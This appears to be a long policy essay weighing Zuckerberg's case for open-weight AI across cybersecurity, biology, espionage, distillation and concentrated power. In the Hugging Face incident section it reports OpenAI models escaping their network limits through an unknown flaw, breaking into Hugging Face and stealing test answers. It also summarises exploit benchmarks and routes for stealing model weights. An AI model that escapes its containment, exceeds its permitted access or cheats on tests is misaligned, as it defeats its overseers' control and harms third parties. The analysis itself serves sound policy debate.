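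Marginal risk can also mislead when a developer compares a new model only with other open models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta found that Code World Model, its open-weight model for programming, did no better on biological and chemical tests than similar open models, including its own Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable for one release, but each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raised the risk by 10 per cent, each would look harmless compared with the one before, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

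### The evidence from computer security

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software since Zuckerberg spoke to Patel, and open models gain some of this ability a few months after closed ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model's hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

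One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest closed model in the comparison. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32 per cent when CAISI tested it later.

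This test gives the model the fix, so it measures how well the model can use a published fix to build an attack on people who have not installed it yet. Delays in installing fixes are the weak point in Zuckerberg's idea of a world that upgrades together. Two months after the Heartbleed fix came out, hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked it. Slow organisations have often been safe for a while because building an attack took skill and time, and open models reduce the need for both.

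*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, that more investment favours defence, applies only if companies actually invest. An attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network with no active defender. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The institute judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. On the V8 flaws, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never achieved a full exploit, while leading US models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks.

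An attack that succeeded once in ten tries is still a threat because the attacker can repeat it. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

These results support part of Zuckerberg's argument. Large and mostly law-abiding organisations have the strongest AI, and they reach each level of ability before criminals with open models do. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, quotes the UK institute's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. But defenders have this window because the best models are closed. If Anthropic and OpenAI had released their models' weights immediately, attackers and defenders would have had the same models from the start and differed only in computing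 power.

### The Hugging Face incident

Zuckerberg recently used the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay he signed on 10 August 2026, he wrote that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models to "patch vulnerabilities".

Hugging Face described the incident somewhat differently in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reported that an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They also fixed the flaws that had let the attacker in, but Hugging Face does not credit an open model with those fixes.

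The open model was still a great help. It did the analysis that closed models' safeguards had blocked, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so the company did not have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider. This is good evidence that open weights help defenders, especially those without a special arrangement with a closed developer. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models. After the attack, OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Such programmes can solve the same problem, but only for organisations that the developer has already approved.

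The incident fits less well with the idea that stronger AI will protect the defender. OpenAI (2026) explained that the attackers were its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, whose hacking skills it was testing with some safeguards turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that limited their internet access, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

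The stronger AI was on the attacking side, and it got in. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 well behind even GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and rebuilt the affected machines, a respectable result for the weaker side. But Zuckerberg's argument depends on defenders having the stronger AI. The incident is arguably better evidence for his worry about a few companies holding the best AI.

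Elsewhere in the essay he retells the time-travel story on a larger scale, arguing that one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, all systems would be more secure than they are today. He also states the point about computing power more clearly than he did in 2024, writing that defenders will get more intelligence "from the same models" and will sometimes have more advanced models too. He expects the case to become conclusive once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, that is the bottom row of the table, where defenders have found every flaw.

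To give defenders extra help in the years before that, he proposes that frontier developers commit engineers to securing critical systems and give the government unfinished versions of new models so that officials can patch those systems early. He also accepts that the government may need a temporary advantage in using new systems. This is a sensible answer to the problem of timing, but it implies that giving everyone the same model on the same day may not be enough.

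### Biology

The argument is harder to apply to biology at almost every step. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost. A vaccine needs trials and factories, and somebody has to give it to each person. Miotti told TIME that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to reach people. More computing power might speed up the design of a treatment, but it does much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery.

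Even the design stage may favour attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts protein structures, where a very capable system may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions, biosecurity looks more like missile defence than software, because defenders would have to prepare for every plausible pathogen in advance.

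But attackers also have physical work to do, since someone who knows how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main barrier. Those models are now very old, and Patel was worried about practical advice on a failed experiment, which a search engine cannot easily give.

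Zuckerberg suggested to Patel that dangerous knowledge could be left out of a model's training, and later research supports the idea. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered text. Their software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the main training documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep some of them late in training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The resulting models resisted hostile retraining for 10,000 steps, the longest attack the team tried.

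The models were small, and the team did not build them to compete with the best of that size. The tests asked about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, and answering such questions is much easier than making a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous material that somebody supplied, and no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such material could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a long procedure that a beginner would need explained.

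Filtering also has a drawback for defence that Zuckerberg did not mention. Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could filter its model and then let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The developer of an open model does not know who its users are, so it cannot tell which ones to trust. Zuckerberg hoped that AI would help defenders understand biological threats, but a model trained without that knowledge would need a lot of outside information to do so.

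Evidence about the danger of current open-weight models is thin. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* estimated that the company's open-weight model gpt-oss would, at worst, be less dangerous than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the developer Reflection ran a small trial comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) concluded that neither model gave them material help. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered a single pathogen, and had so few participants that one unusual result affected what Reflection could conclude. The finding is only mildly reassuring, because a small trial can easily miss a moderate effect.

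Closed models may be more capable than open ones of helping people pursue biological weapons. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 stronger protections because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model would give experts comparable help with new ones.

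Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out such help. The best open models have almost certainly overtaken Opus 4 in general ability, yet Reflection found no material help from two of them. Anthropic may have acted early, or small trials on paper may fail to measure what matters. The two companies also applied different standards, since failing to rule out a danger requires much less evidence than demonstrating one.

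Open models probably do not yet give novices much help with biological weapons, but this could change fairly soon. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's general ability as equal to that of a closed model released six months earlier, although the lag in biology may be different. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did.

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg treats biology more cautiously than hacking, calling for "additional humility" because history gives little idea of how likely an attack is. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Meanwhile, he wants developers to keep reducing the risks in their models, and governments to control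 dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He expects physical goods to be easier to control than knowledge.

Much of this is sensible, because controls on materials can stop an attack whether or not anyone has removed a model's safeguards. But it differs from the defence he described to Patel, in which a stronger AI protects people from a weaker one. Regulators and laboratory suppliers now provide much of the protection, though AI still helps by finding treatments faster. He no longer mentions leaving knowledge out of training, and he warns that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralisation.

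His appeal to history is weaker. A lack of profit may explain why so few people have made biological weapons, but surely the difficulty of making them is also a reason, and people worry that AI will make this easier. Waiting for examples of harm is also especially risky with open weights, because Meta could not recall a model that had helped with the first attack.

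## Whether secrecy is futile against Chinese espionage

Defenders get time to prepare for new hacking abilities only while the strongest models stay closed. Zuckerberg's third argument is that American companies could not keep those models closed to China. He made it in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1.

Much of the letter is about business, such as Meta's long quarrel with Apple over what it may build for the iPhone. But lawmakers were considering limits on open releases at the time, and TIME called the letter "a deft political move". One of the bills, the ENFORCE Act in Congress, would have let the government restrict exports of AI systems, so it mattered in practice whether such a restriction could keep a model out of China. Zuckerberg argued that it could not:

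1. China is good at espionage and will try to steal the best American models.
2. A finished model fits on a thumb drive, so stealing it is relatively easy.
3. Most technology companies are far from secure enough to make this hard.
4. If all American models were closed, China would therefore have the leading ones anyway, along with a few big companies.
5. Startups, universities and small businesses would miss out, and America might lose its lead altogether.

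Closing the models, he concluded, "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies".

### What he said aloud

Zuckerberg's two interviews from the same day are less clear on this point. In the Bloomberg broadcast, which Coconote transcribed, Chang asked him where China stood on AI, and he began by saying he didn't "personally know a ton". He then argued against locking models down, but did not mention theft. He said America thrives on decentralised innovation, so secrecy would "hamstring us", as he put it in Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024).

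The excerpts that Cheung published from the other interview do not discuss China. The full video, *Mark Zuckerberg on Llama 3.1, Open Source, AI Agents, Safety, and more*, has a chapter on "open source and global competition" that lasts just over two minutes, so Zuckerberg may well have made the argument there.

Three months earlier, Patel had told Zuckerberg there was a case in which Meta should not publish a model's architecture, because China could use it to catch up and then win an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves itself. Patel thought Meta should keep its options open. Zuckerberg answered "Yeah", and they went on to talk about the metaverse.

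Zuckerberg made the theft argument aloud in January 2025, to the podcaster Joe Rogan. According to Speak AI's *#2255*, a machine-made transcript, he doubted that anyone could lock AI down. If America tried, he said, only the big companies would have it, plus "the Chinese government that steals it from them". He accepted that adversaries might also get open models, and said that building AI into many different systems would protect against that. His espionage argument therefore depends on his argument about stronger defenders. Rogan agreed with him and did not ask how the theft would happen.

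The letter contains the fullest version of Zuckerberg's argument, and that is the version to test. It includes the thumb drive and the companies' poor security, which he did not mention to Rogan.

### The size of the file

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta also published a less precise version that uses one byte per weight and takes up 405 gigabytes. Shops already sold thumb drives that held a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), so either version would fit on one, as Zuckerberg said. Running the stolen model is not very hard either, since the smaller version fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

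Once somebody can read the file containing a model's weights, its size will not stop them from taking it. But this is true of nearly every valuable secret, including a bank's customer records, and it doesn't affect how hard the file is to reach. Developers keep weights on servers in data centres, where an employee cannot simply walk up and plug in a drive. A thief has to get past the access controls, find the file and move it out without setting off an alarm.

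Large files even give defenders a small advantage, because a company can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold its weights.

| Format | Size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Time to copy at 10 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two bytes per weight | 810 GB | 1 hour 48 minutes | 7.5 days |
| One byte per weight | 405 GB | 54 minutes | 3.75 days |

At the slower speed, the company has days to notice the transfer. Anthropic announced limits of this kind on outgoing traffic when it strengthened its security in May 2025, and explained that they make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. The limits don't stop a thief who has physical access to the machines, and a patient thief can send the file out in small pieces.

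### Getting in

RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard study of this problem, *Securing AI Model Weights*, two months before Zuckerberg's letter. The study lists 38 ways to steal a model, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting an unknown flaw in software. Others involve bribing or threatening an employee, getting a spy hired, breaking into a building, or tampering with equipment before it reaches the company. Encrypting the weights does little good if the thief has recruited an engineer who is allowed to read them.

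They also defined five security levels, by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or malicious insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
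| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, with the theft as a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

If China treats American models as a top priority, Zuckerberg was right about secrecy in 2024, because a company needed level 5 security to protect them. The RAND researchers did not think any developer could reach that level at the time, and they expected it to require help from national security agencies.

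Developers have since become more careful, but probably not careful enough. In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring a second person's approval for access to weights. It said its new measures should stop criminals and most corporate spies, but did not claim they would stop a state programme aimed specifically at Anthropic. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see its most sensitive work, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and blocked outgoing connections unless staff approved them. Yet the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first got past OpenAI's limits on their internet access. The incident did not involve stolen weights, but it shows that controls on outgoing traffic can fail and that AI is now good at finding ways around them.

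The known leaks mostly came through people who already had access. The first Llama leaked after Meta shared it with researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had not released to the public. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese startups. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Ding's case is the closest of these to what Zuckerberg feared, but he took designs and software, not a model's weights. When Zuckerberg wrote his letter, nobody had publicly confirmed that China had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence of safety, since a competent spy agency would not announce a theft and the company might never find out.

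Zuckerberg's argument also addresses only one of the groups that worry opponents of open releases. Even if no company can stop China's best spies, a company at RAND's level 3 can stop most criminals. A Chinese agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, since wider use would reveal the theft and help the American developer trace it. Publishing the weights gives them to criminals who could not have stolen them, as well as to China.

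### What delay is worth

Miotti replied to the letter in TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". This dismisses Zuckerberg's argument a little too quickly. If theft were certain and immediate, he would be right, because China would have the model either way and closing it would only keep it from other people. But the letter supports only the weaker claim that theft is likely at some point.

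Suppose Chinese developers would need eight months to match a closed American model, and spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing it sooner, taking three months on average when they succeed. China then waits an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 months. If the chance of theft is 90 per cent, the average wait is still 3.5 months. With an open release, there is no wait. These figures are invented, but they show that keeping a model closed delays China unless theft is both nearly certain and very fast.

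Delaying the theft of a model's weights helps if somebody uses the time. Software companies can fix flaws that the new model finds, and the government can learn what the model is capable of before its adversaries do. A thief also has to break in again for each new model, and each attempt risks discovery. When a company publishes its weights, a foreign government can download them without spying, and Chinese military researchers did build on Llama, whose weights Meta had published.

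Zuckerberg puts a high value on small leads. He told Bloomberg that even a lead of several months over China could "compound" into a clear advantage. In Meta's August 2026 essay, he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and warned that a policy delaying American releases by a single month could put American leadership at serious risk. By the same reasoning, delaying China by a month should also matter.

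Zuckerberg has a partial answer, since his essay is mostly about competition for users, who always want the best model available. An American company that holds a model back for a month may lose customers to a Chinese rival, but one that publishes its weights on time can keep them, even though the rival also has the weights. On this view, American leadership depends more on having the most users than on exclusive possession of the models. That is reasonable for commerce but not for military or hacking abilities, where it matters a great deal whether an adversary has the same model. In the same passage, Zuckerberg also says it is important to "slow geopolitical rivals".

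His plans for national defence depend on secrecy too. He told Chang that leading companies should work with the government so that national defence has "a perpetual first mover advantage". But an open release gives everyone the model on the same day. To give the government a new Llama six months before China gets it, Meta would have to keep the weights secret for that long, which the letter says companies can't do. His 2026 proposal to give the government unfinished versions of new models would also require secrecy. It would put more copies in more places, although one of RAND's main recommendations was to keep fewer copies.

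A company with poor security can publish its weights or improve its security. The RAND researchers, who started from much the same view of Chinese spies as Zuckerberg, recommended improving security. They wanted companies to store weights on a few tightly controlled systems, let fewer employees read them, restrict the software that connects to them, and prepare for disloyal staff. Zuckerberg's letter does not explain why companies should not try this. He could argue that it costs too much or slows research, which has some merit because researchers need to work with the weights every day. But he would then have to compare the drawbacks of protecting weights with those of publishing them, rather than just claim that secrecy "will not work."

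### Who goes without

The letter's argument also depends on closed models doing real damage at home, which Zuckerberg overstates. A startup or university can still pay to use a closed model. It gives up the control that comes with open weights, which is a real loss, especially for researchers and for companies with sensitive data, but much less serious than going without leading AI altogether. Zuckerberg's description is more accurate if closed developers charge very high prices or refuse customers, as some have done with their strongest hacking models.

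He was also describing a world with only closed models, which no American company or government could bring about alone. In April 2025 he told Patel that Llama had gone from the only innovative open model to one of many good ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many startups would presumably turn to Chinese models. This supports Zuckerberg's wider case for American open models, but it also means that closing Llama would harm startups much less than he suggested in July 2024.

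Zuckerberg's warning that closed development might cost America the lead has not held up well. America's strongest models in 2026 are closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they are some months ahead of the best Chinese models. These companies benefited from earlier openness. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Meta's free PyTorch software is widely used to train them. But a country can publish research and tools without publishing the weights of each new model.

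### Chips and weights

Zuckerberg does think America can keep some things from China. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later the government blocked sales of the H800 too, but DeepSeek had already bought some, and it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

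In April 2025 Patel asked Zuckerberg whether China might win by building power plants and data centres faster. Zuckerberg called it a real competition, but said the chip controls were "clearly working in a way". He said DeepSeek's engineers had spent their time making weaker chips work well together, which American companies did not have to do. He thought this was why DeepSeek's main models handled only text, while new American ones also handled images and voice.

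The explanation is partly a guess. DeepSeek had released a separate image model that January, and its efficiency work also made its models cheap to train. Still, his opinion has not changed, and in the 2026 essay he wrote that chip controls had slowed foreign developers and that the government should continue them. But the Trump administration had already agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

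Smugglers bring banned chips into China, yet Zuckerberg does not conclude that Nvidia should sell its best chips to everyone. It seems inconsistent to support chip controls despite smuggling while calling controls on models futile because they leak.

The best reply is that withholding works for chips but not for knowledge. Chips are physical objects, and very few factories can make the most advanced ones. A smuggler needs another shipment to get more chips, but someone who steals a model can copy it for every computer in the country. Partly successful controls are therefore worth a lot for chips but much less for a model, because a single theft undoes all the earlier protection. Zuckerberg makes a similar point about biological weapons in the essay, where he writes that physical components should be easier to control than the spread of knowledge.

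The reply works well for ideas, because engineers change jobs and talk at conferences, and a new training method may take only a paragraph to explain. But nobody can memorise 405 billion weights or work them out from a rumour, and a company can keep them in a few places. An intruder could copy them easily, but until someone gains access, they are about as easy to guard as a warehouse of chips.

Publishing weights can also undo part of what chip controls achieve. Chips are scarce in China, and training a large model takes many of them. According to Meta, training its 405-billion-parameter model took about 31 million hours of H100 time. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time for V3. By publishing its model, Meta gave developers who were short of chips the result of about eleven times as much chip time as DeepSeek later used.

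But V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, and it was the better model by DeepSeek's tests. Keeping the 405-billion model secret would have delayed China by about five months at most, unless DeepSeek had learned a lot from Llama. China did not have to steal an equivalent model because it could soon build one, which supports Zuckerberg's conclusion for that release, though for a different reason from the one in his letter. The argument is weaker for a model far ahead of anything China can make, which is also the kind spies would most want.

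### Distillation

A rival can copy much of a closed model's ability without breaking in, by signing up as a customer and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, which it does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

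In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese government denied the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had promised a crackdown. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter chip controls, so it had reasons to publicise the numbers. But the numbers are specific, and other American developers have made similar complaints.

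Even if a company guarded its weights perfectly, a rival could copy some of the model's abilities, because the company has to show the model's answers to paying customers. This is better evidence for Zuckerberg than anything in his July 2024 letter, where the only leak he discussed was theft of the weights.

But distillation gives a rival much less than the weights would. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, nearly 500 times as many. Training on the answers can improve a model's coding or reasoning, but the rival must already have a capable model and the chips to train it. Open weights can supply that starting model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published versions of Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1.

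Zuckerberg's estimate that distillation keeps 90 or 95 per cent of a model's intelligence does not apply to this case. He was talking about developers who have the weights of a model like Behemoth. They can see the probability the larger model gives to every possible next word, and train a smaller one to match. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, and often just a summary of the reasoning behind it.

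A closed developer can also detect misuse and cut off access. Anthropic could count the exchanges because they passed through its servers, and it could ban the accounts. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that it had shut down the accounts involved. Some of the attacks had succeeded before it acted, so the protection is imperfect. If the group had used a downloaded copy of Llama, Meta could not have seen the campaign.

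In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation rather than treating it as a leak to be stopped. He upholds the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and says America cannot lead if it restricts itself here. Meta has an obvious interest in this position. Zuckerberg had promoted the 405-billion-parameter Llama to Bloomberg as a "teacher" from which other organisations could make their own models, and open developers everywhere rely on the practice. His defence of distillation fits his view that knowledge spreads whatever governments do. It is harder to reconcile with his wish to slow China down, because the time Chinese companies save by learning from American models shortens the lead he calls so valuable.

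## Whether concentrated power is the greater danger

Zuckerberg wants a lead over China partly because he fears what an untrustworthy holder of the strongest AI might do with it. This fourth argument began in June 2023, when Fridman told him that building a general AI might make him the most powerful man in the world and asked whether he worried that the power would corrupt him. Zuckerberg replied, "What a question," and started talking about open source.

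Zuckerberg didn't think a small number of organisations should have such AI unless it was also more broadly available. He said history showed that "unipolar advances" and imbalances of power lead to strange situations, but he gave no examples. He never said whether power would corrupt him. His answer implies that it shouldn't matter much, because if everyone has the AI, nobody needs to trust him. But this reasoning holds only if he gives the AI away, and he told Fridman in the same conversation that he hadn't decided whether to do so as it approached superintelligence.

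When Fridman interviewed him again in September, Zuckerberg said twice that he did not want a single superintelligence. He was describing Meta's new chatbots, which included customer service agents for small businesses and a text adventure with Snoop Dogg as the dungeon master. He said people don't work with one person on everything, so they would want a variety of AIs. This is a prediction about customers and has little to do with safety. Meta was building all these characters on Llama 2, and a company can offer many personalities without giving up any power.

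He made the full argument to Patel in April 2024, first calling concentrated AI potentially as dangerous as widespread AI. He then said he stayed up at night worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" than about an AI system doing something bad, and he called this potentially a much bigger risk. Patel asked whether he meant that somebody could overthrow the government with a weapon nobody else had. "Or just cause a lot of mayhem," Zuckerberg replied. He thought the best protection was probably a good open source AI that became the standard and in many ways the leader.

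Zuckerberg gave Patel some reasons to take concentrated power seriously, but hardly any for considering it a greater danger than AI that misbehaves. Patel then asked what he would do if Llama 4, with billions of copies in use, lied because it thought nobody was watching. Zuckerberg said he was mostly seeing hallucination, meaning confident mistakes, and that the deception he worried about most was people using AI to spread misinformation. He had answered a question about AI misbehaving by talking about people misusing it. That was reasonable in 2024, when models could do little on their own. By August 2026, several companies' models had hacked outside organisations during tests, but he said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation still worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raised.

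### A hostile government, an untrustworthy company and Apple

When Zuckerberg talks about concentrated power, he may mean a hostile government, an untrustworthy company, or a gatekeeper such as Apple that decides what other companies can build. Publishing weights helps with some of these problems much more than others.

Zuckerberg's fear of a hostile government is clearly about safety. A state with far better AI than anyone else could break into other countries' systems or suppress its own citizens. But publishing Llama does not reduce that state's capabilities, since it can download the open model and keep its own better one. Publication only improves what everybody else has, so it closes the gap only if the best open model is about as good as the best secret one. This is presumably why he told Patel that open AI should become the leader. That is hard to achieve, because closed developers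 can use every model and idea that open developers publish while keeping their own work private.

An untrustworthy company could also endanger the public, for example by using its AI to manipulate people or evade the law. Or it could beat its competitors. In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warns that a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others and make the economy less dynamic. This would be bad for most people, but the harm is economic. He says little about the possibility that the untrustworthy company is Meta, although Fridman's question gave him an opportunity to discuss it. He does write that no one, including him, should make decisions about superintelligence alone, and he has given Meta's board a role in approving releases.

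Zuckerberg's complaint about gatekeepers is commercial. He told Patel that Apple and Google take a lot of developers' money, but that he was more upset by Apple's refusal to let Meta launch features it had built. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would get the same control over AI products, and he thought Llama was worth building just to keep Meta from being subject to that control. But a blocked feature rarely puts anybody in danger, so this complaint does little to show that open models are safer.

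Open weights work best against a company that controls developers' access, since nobody can cut off a developer who already has a copy of the model. The stakes are much higher with a hostile government, and the benefit of publishing the weights is much less certain. When Zuckerberg treats these as one danger, his good case against Apple can make the safety case look stronger than it is.

### From spreading power to publishing weights

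Even if power over AI should be widely spread, it does not follow that companies should publish weights. That depends on how much of the power comes from having the weights, and a lot of it comes from access to computing hardware. In April 2024 Zuckerberg confirmed to Patel that Meta expected to have 350,000 advanced chips by the end of the year. It had built two clusters of more than 20,000 chips each for training large models. Even so, he said, work on smaller versions of Llama 3 had to wait because the 405-billion-weight model was using the chips.

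In the same interview, he explained that he likes to turn physical things into software because data centres are out of reach for many people, whereas plenty of them can adapt published code. AI only partly fits this pattern, because somebody who downloads the largest Llama 3.1 model may manage to run one copy, while Meta can run thousands. By Zuckerberg's own argument about defenders, two parties with the same weights can therefore have very unequal power.

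The publisher also decides what it releases next and on what terms. Users can fine-tune a released model fairly cheaply, but very few can afford to train its successor. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta moved away from its open-weight strategy with Muse Spark. Developers who had built products on Llama could keep their copies but could not make Meta publish its next model.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West develop this objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open releases can make AI more transparent and let others reuse and extend it. But they argue that openness alone does not spread power, because a few large companies still control most of the computing, data and routes to customers. An open release can even strengthen the company behind it. If outsiders build with Meta's free tools, their work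 fits Meta's systems, so Meta can easily adopt it.

Zuckerberg has described the same effect as a benefit. He told Patel that after Meta published its designs for servers and data centres, the industry standardised on them, suppliers built their production around them, and prices fell, saving Meta billions of dollars. He hoped for something similar with Llama, because if outsiders made it 10 per cent cheaper to run, Meta could save billions more. Other companies also got cheaper servers, so this is hardly exploitation. But whoever buys the most servers saves the most, and the savings don't put a small company on a more equal footing with Meta.

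Some supporters of open AI share the concern. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. This goes a little too far, because a free model also benefits its users. Still, Lane wants as much competition as possible, while Zuckerberg's remedy in 2024 was for one open AI to become the standard.

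A better defence of open weights is that they limit what a powerful company can do to everyone else, even if they don't make everyone equal. If a closed provider raises its prices or refuses a legitimate request, its customers can switch to an open model that is some months behind. This protection is hard to remove because nobody can recall the copies people already have. When closed models' safeguards hindered Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed only a decent model that nobody could withhold, not the strongest model in the world or an enormous data centre.

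This argument is convincing about companies that mistreat their customers. It is less convincing about a government or laboratory with a secret model far ahead of the rest, because an older model may offer little protection against it. The defence also doesn't depend on Meta, since the model that Hugging Face used was Chinese.

In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg relies less on open weights to spread power. He still supports open source and promises to release "some" open models, but he mainly plans to give people superintelligence through agents that Meta runs. Meta would offer a free version, a private mode in which it could not see the user's information, and an auction for people who want to pay for more computing. He says the auction will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct computing to what people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will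 pay, so those with more money will generally get more superintelligence. People who use Meta's agents would also depend on Meta, much as Meta depends on Apple.

Zuckerberg writes that, for the balance of power, the most dangerous scenario is leading laboratories training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". If he means models that nobody outside can use, the criticism applies only to the models OpenAI and Anthropic have not released, since they sell access to the others. If he means that they keep the weights, the criticism also applies to Meta, which kept the weights of Muse Spark.

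### Everyone's superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg illustrates the danger of concentrated power most clearly in the essay, where he asks the reader to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. He then makes the same argument about hacking and business.

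The argument works quite well for lawsuits. A tenant who wants a deposit back often can't afford a lawyer, while a landlord with hundreds of flats has one on call. If both had excellent lawyers, the facts would probably matter more. But this relies on the court, where each side can answer the other before a judge decides, both have to follow the same rules, and the loser can usually appeal.

There would be problems even in court. The landlord could buy more computing in Meta's auction and have the AI work longer on the case. People might file far more lawsuits if each one cost almost nothing, and a human judge might not be able to follow arguments between two superintelligences. But these problems seem manageable, and it would still be worse if only the landlord had a superintelligent lawyer.

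A weapon is different because an attacker can use it before anyone hears the other side. The attacker picks the time and the target, and the victim may learn of the attack only after the damage is done. Owning the same weapon lets the victim retaliate but doesn't protect them from the attack. The threat of retaliation deters only people who expect to be caught and care about what happens to them.

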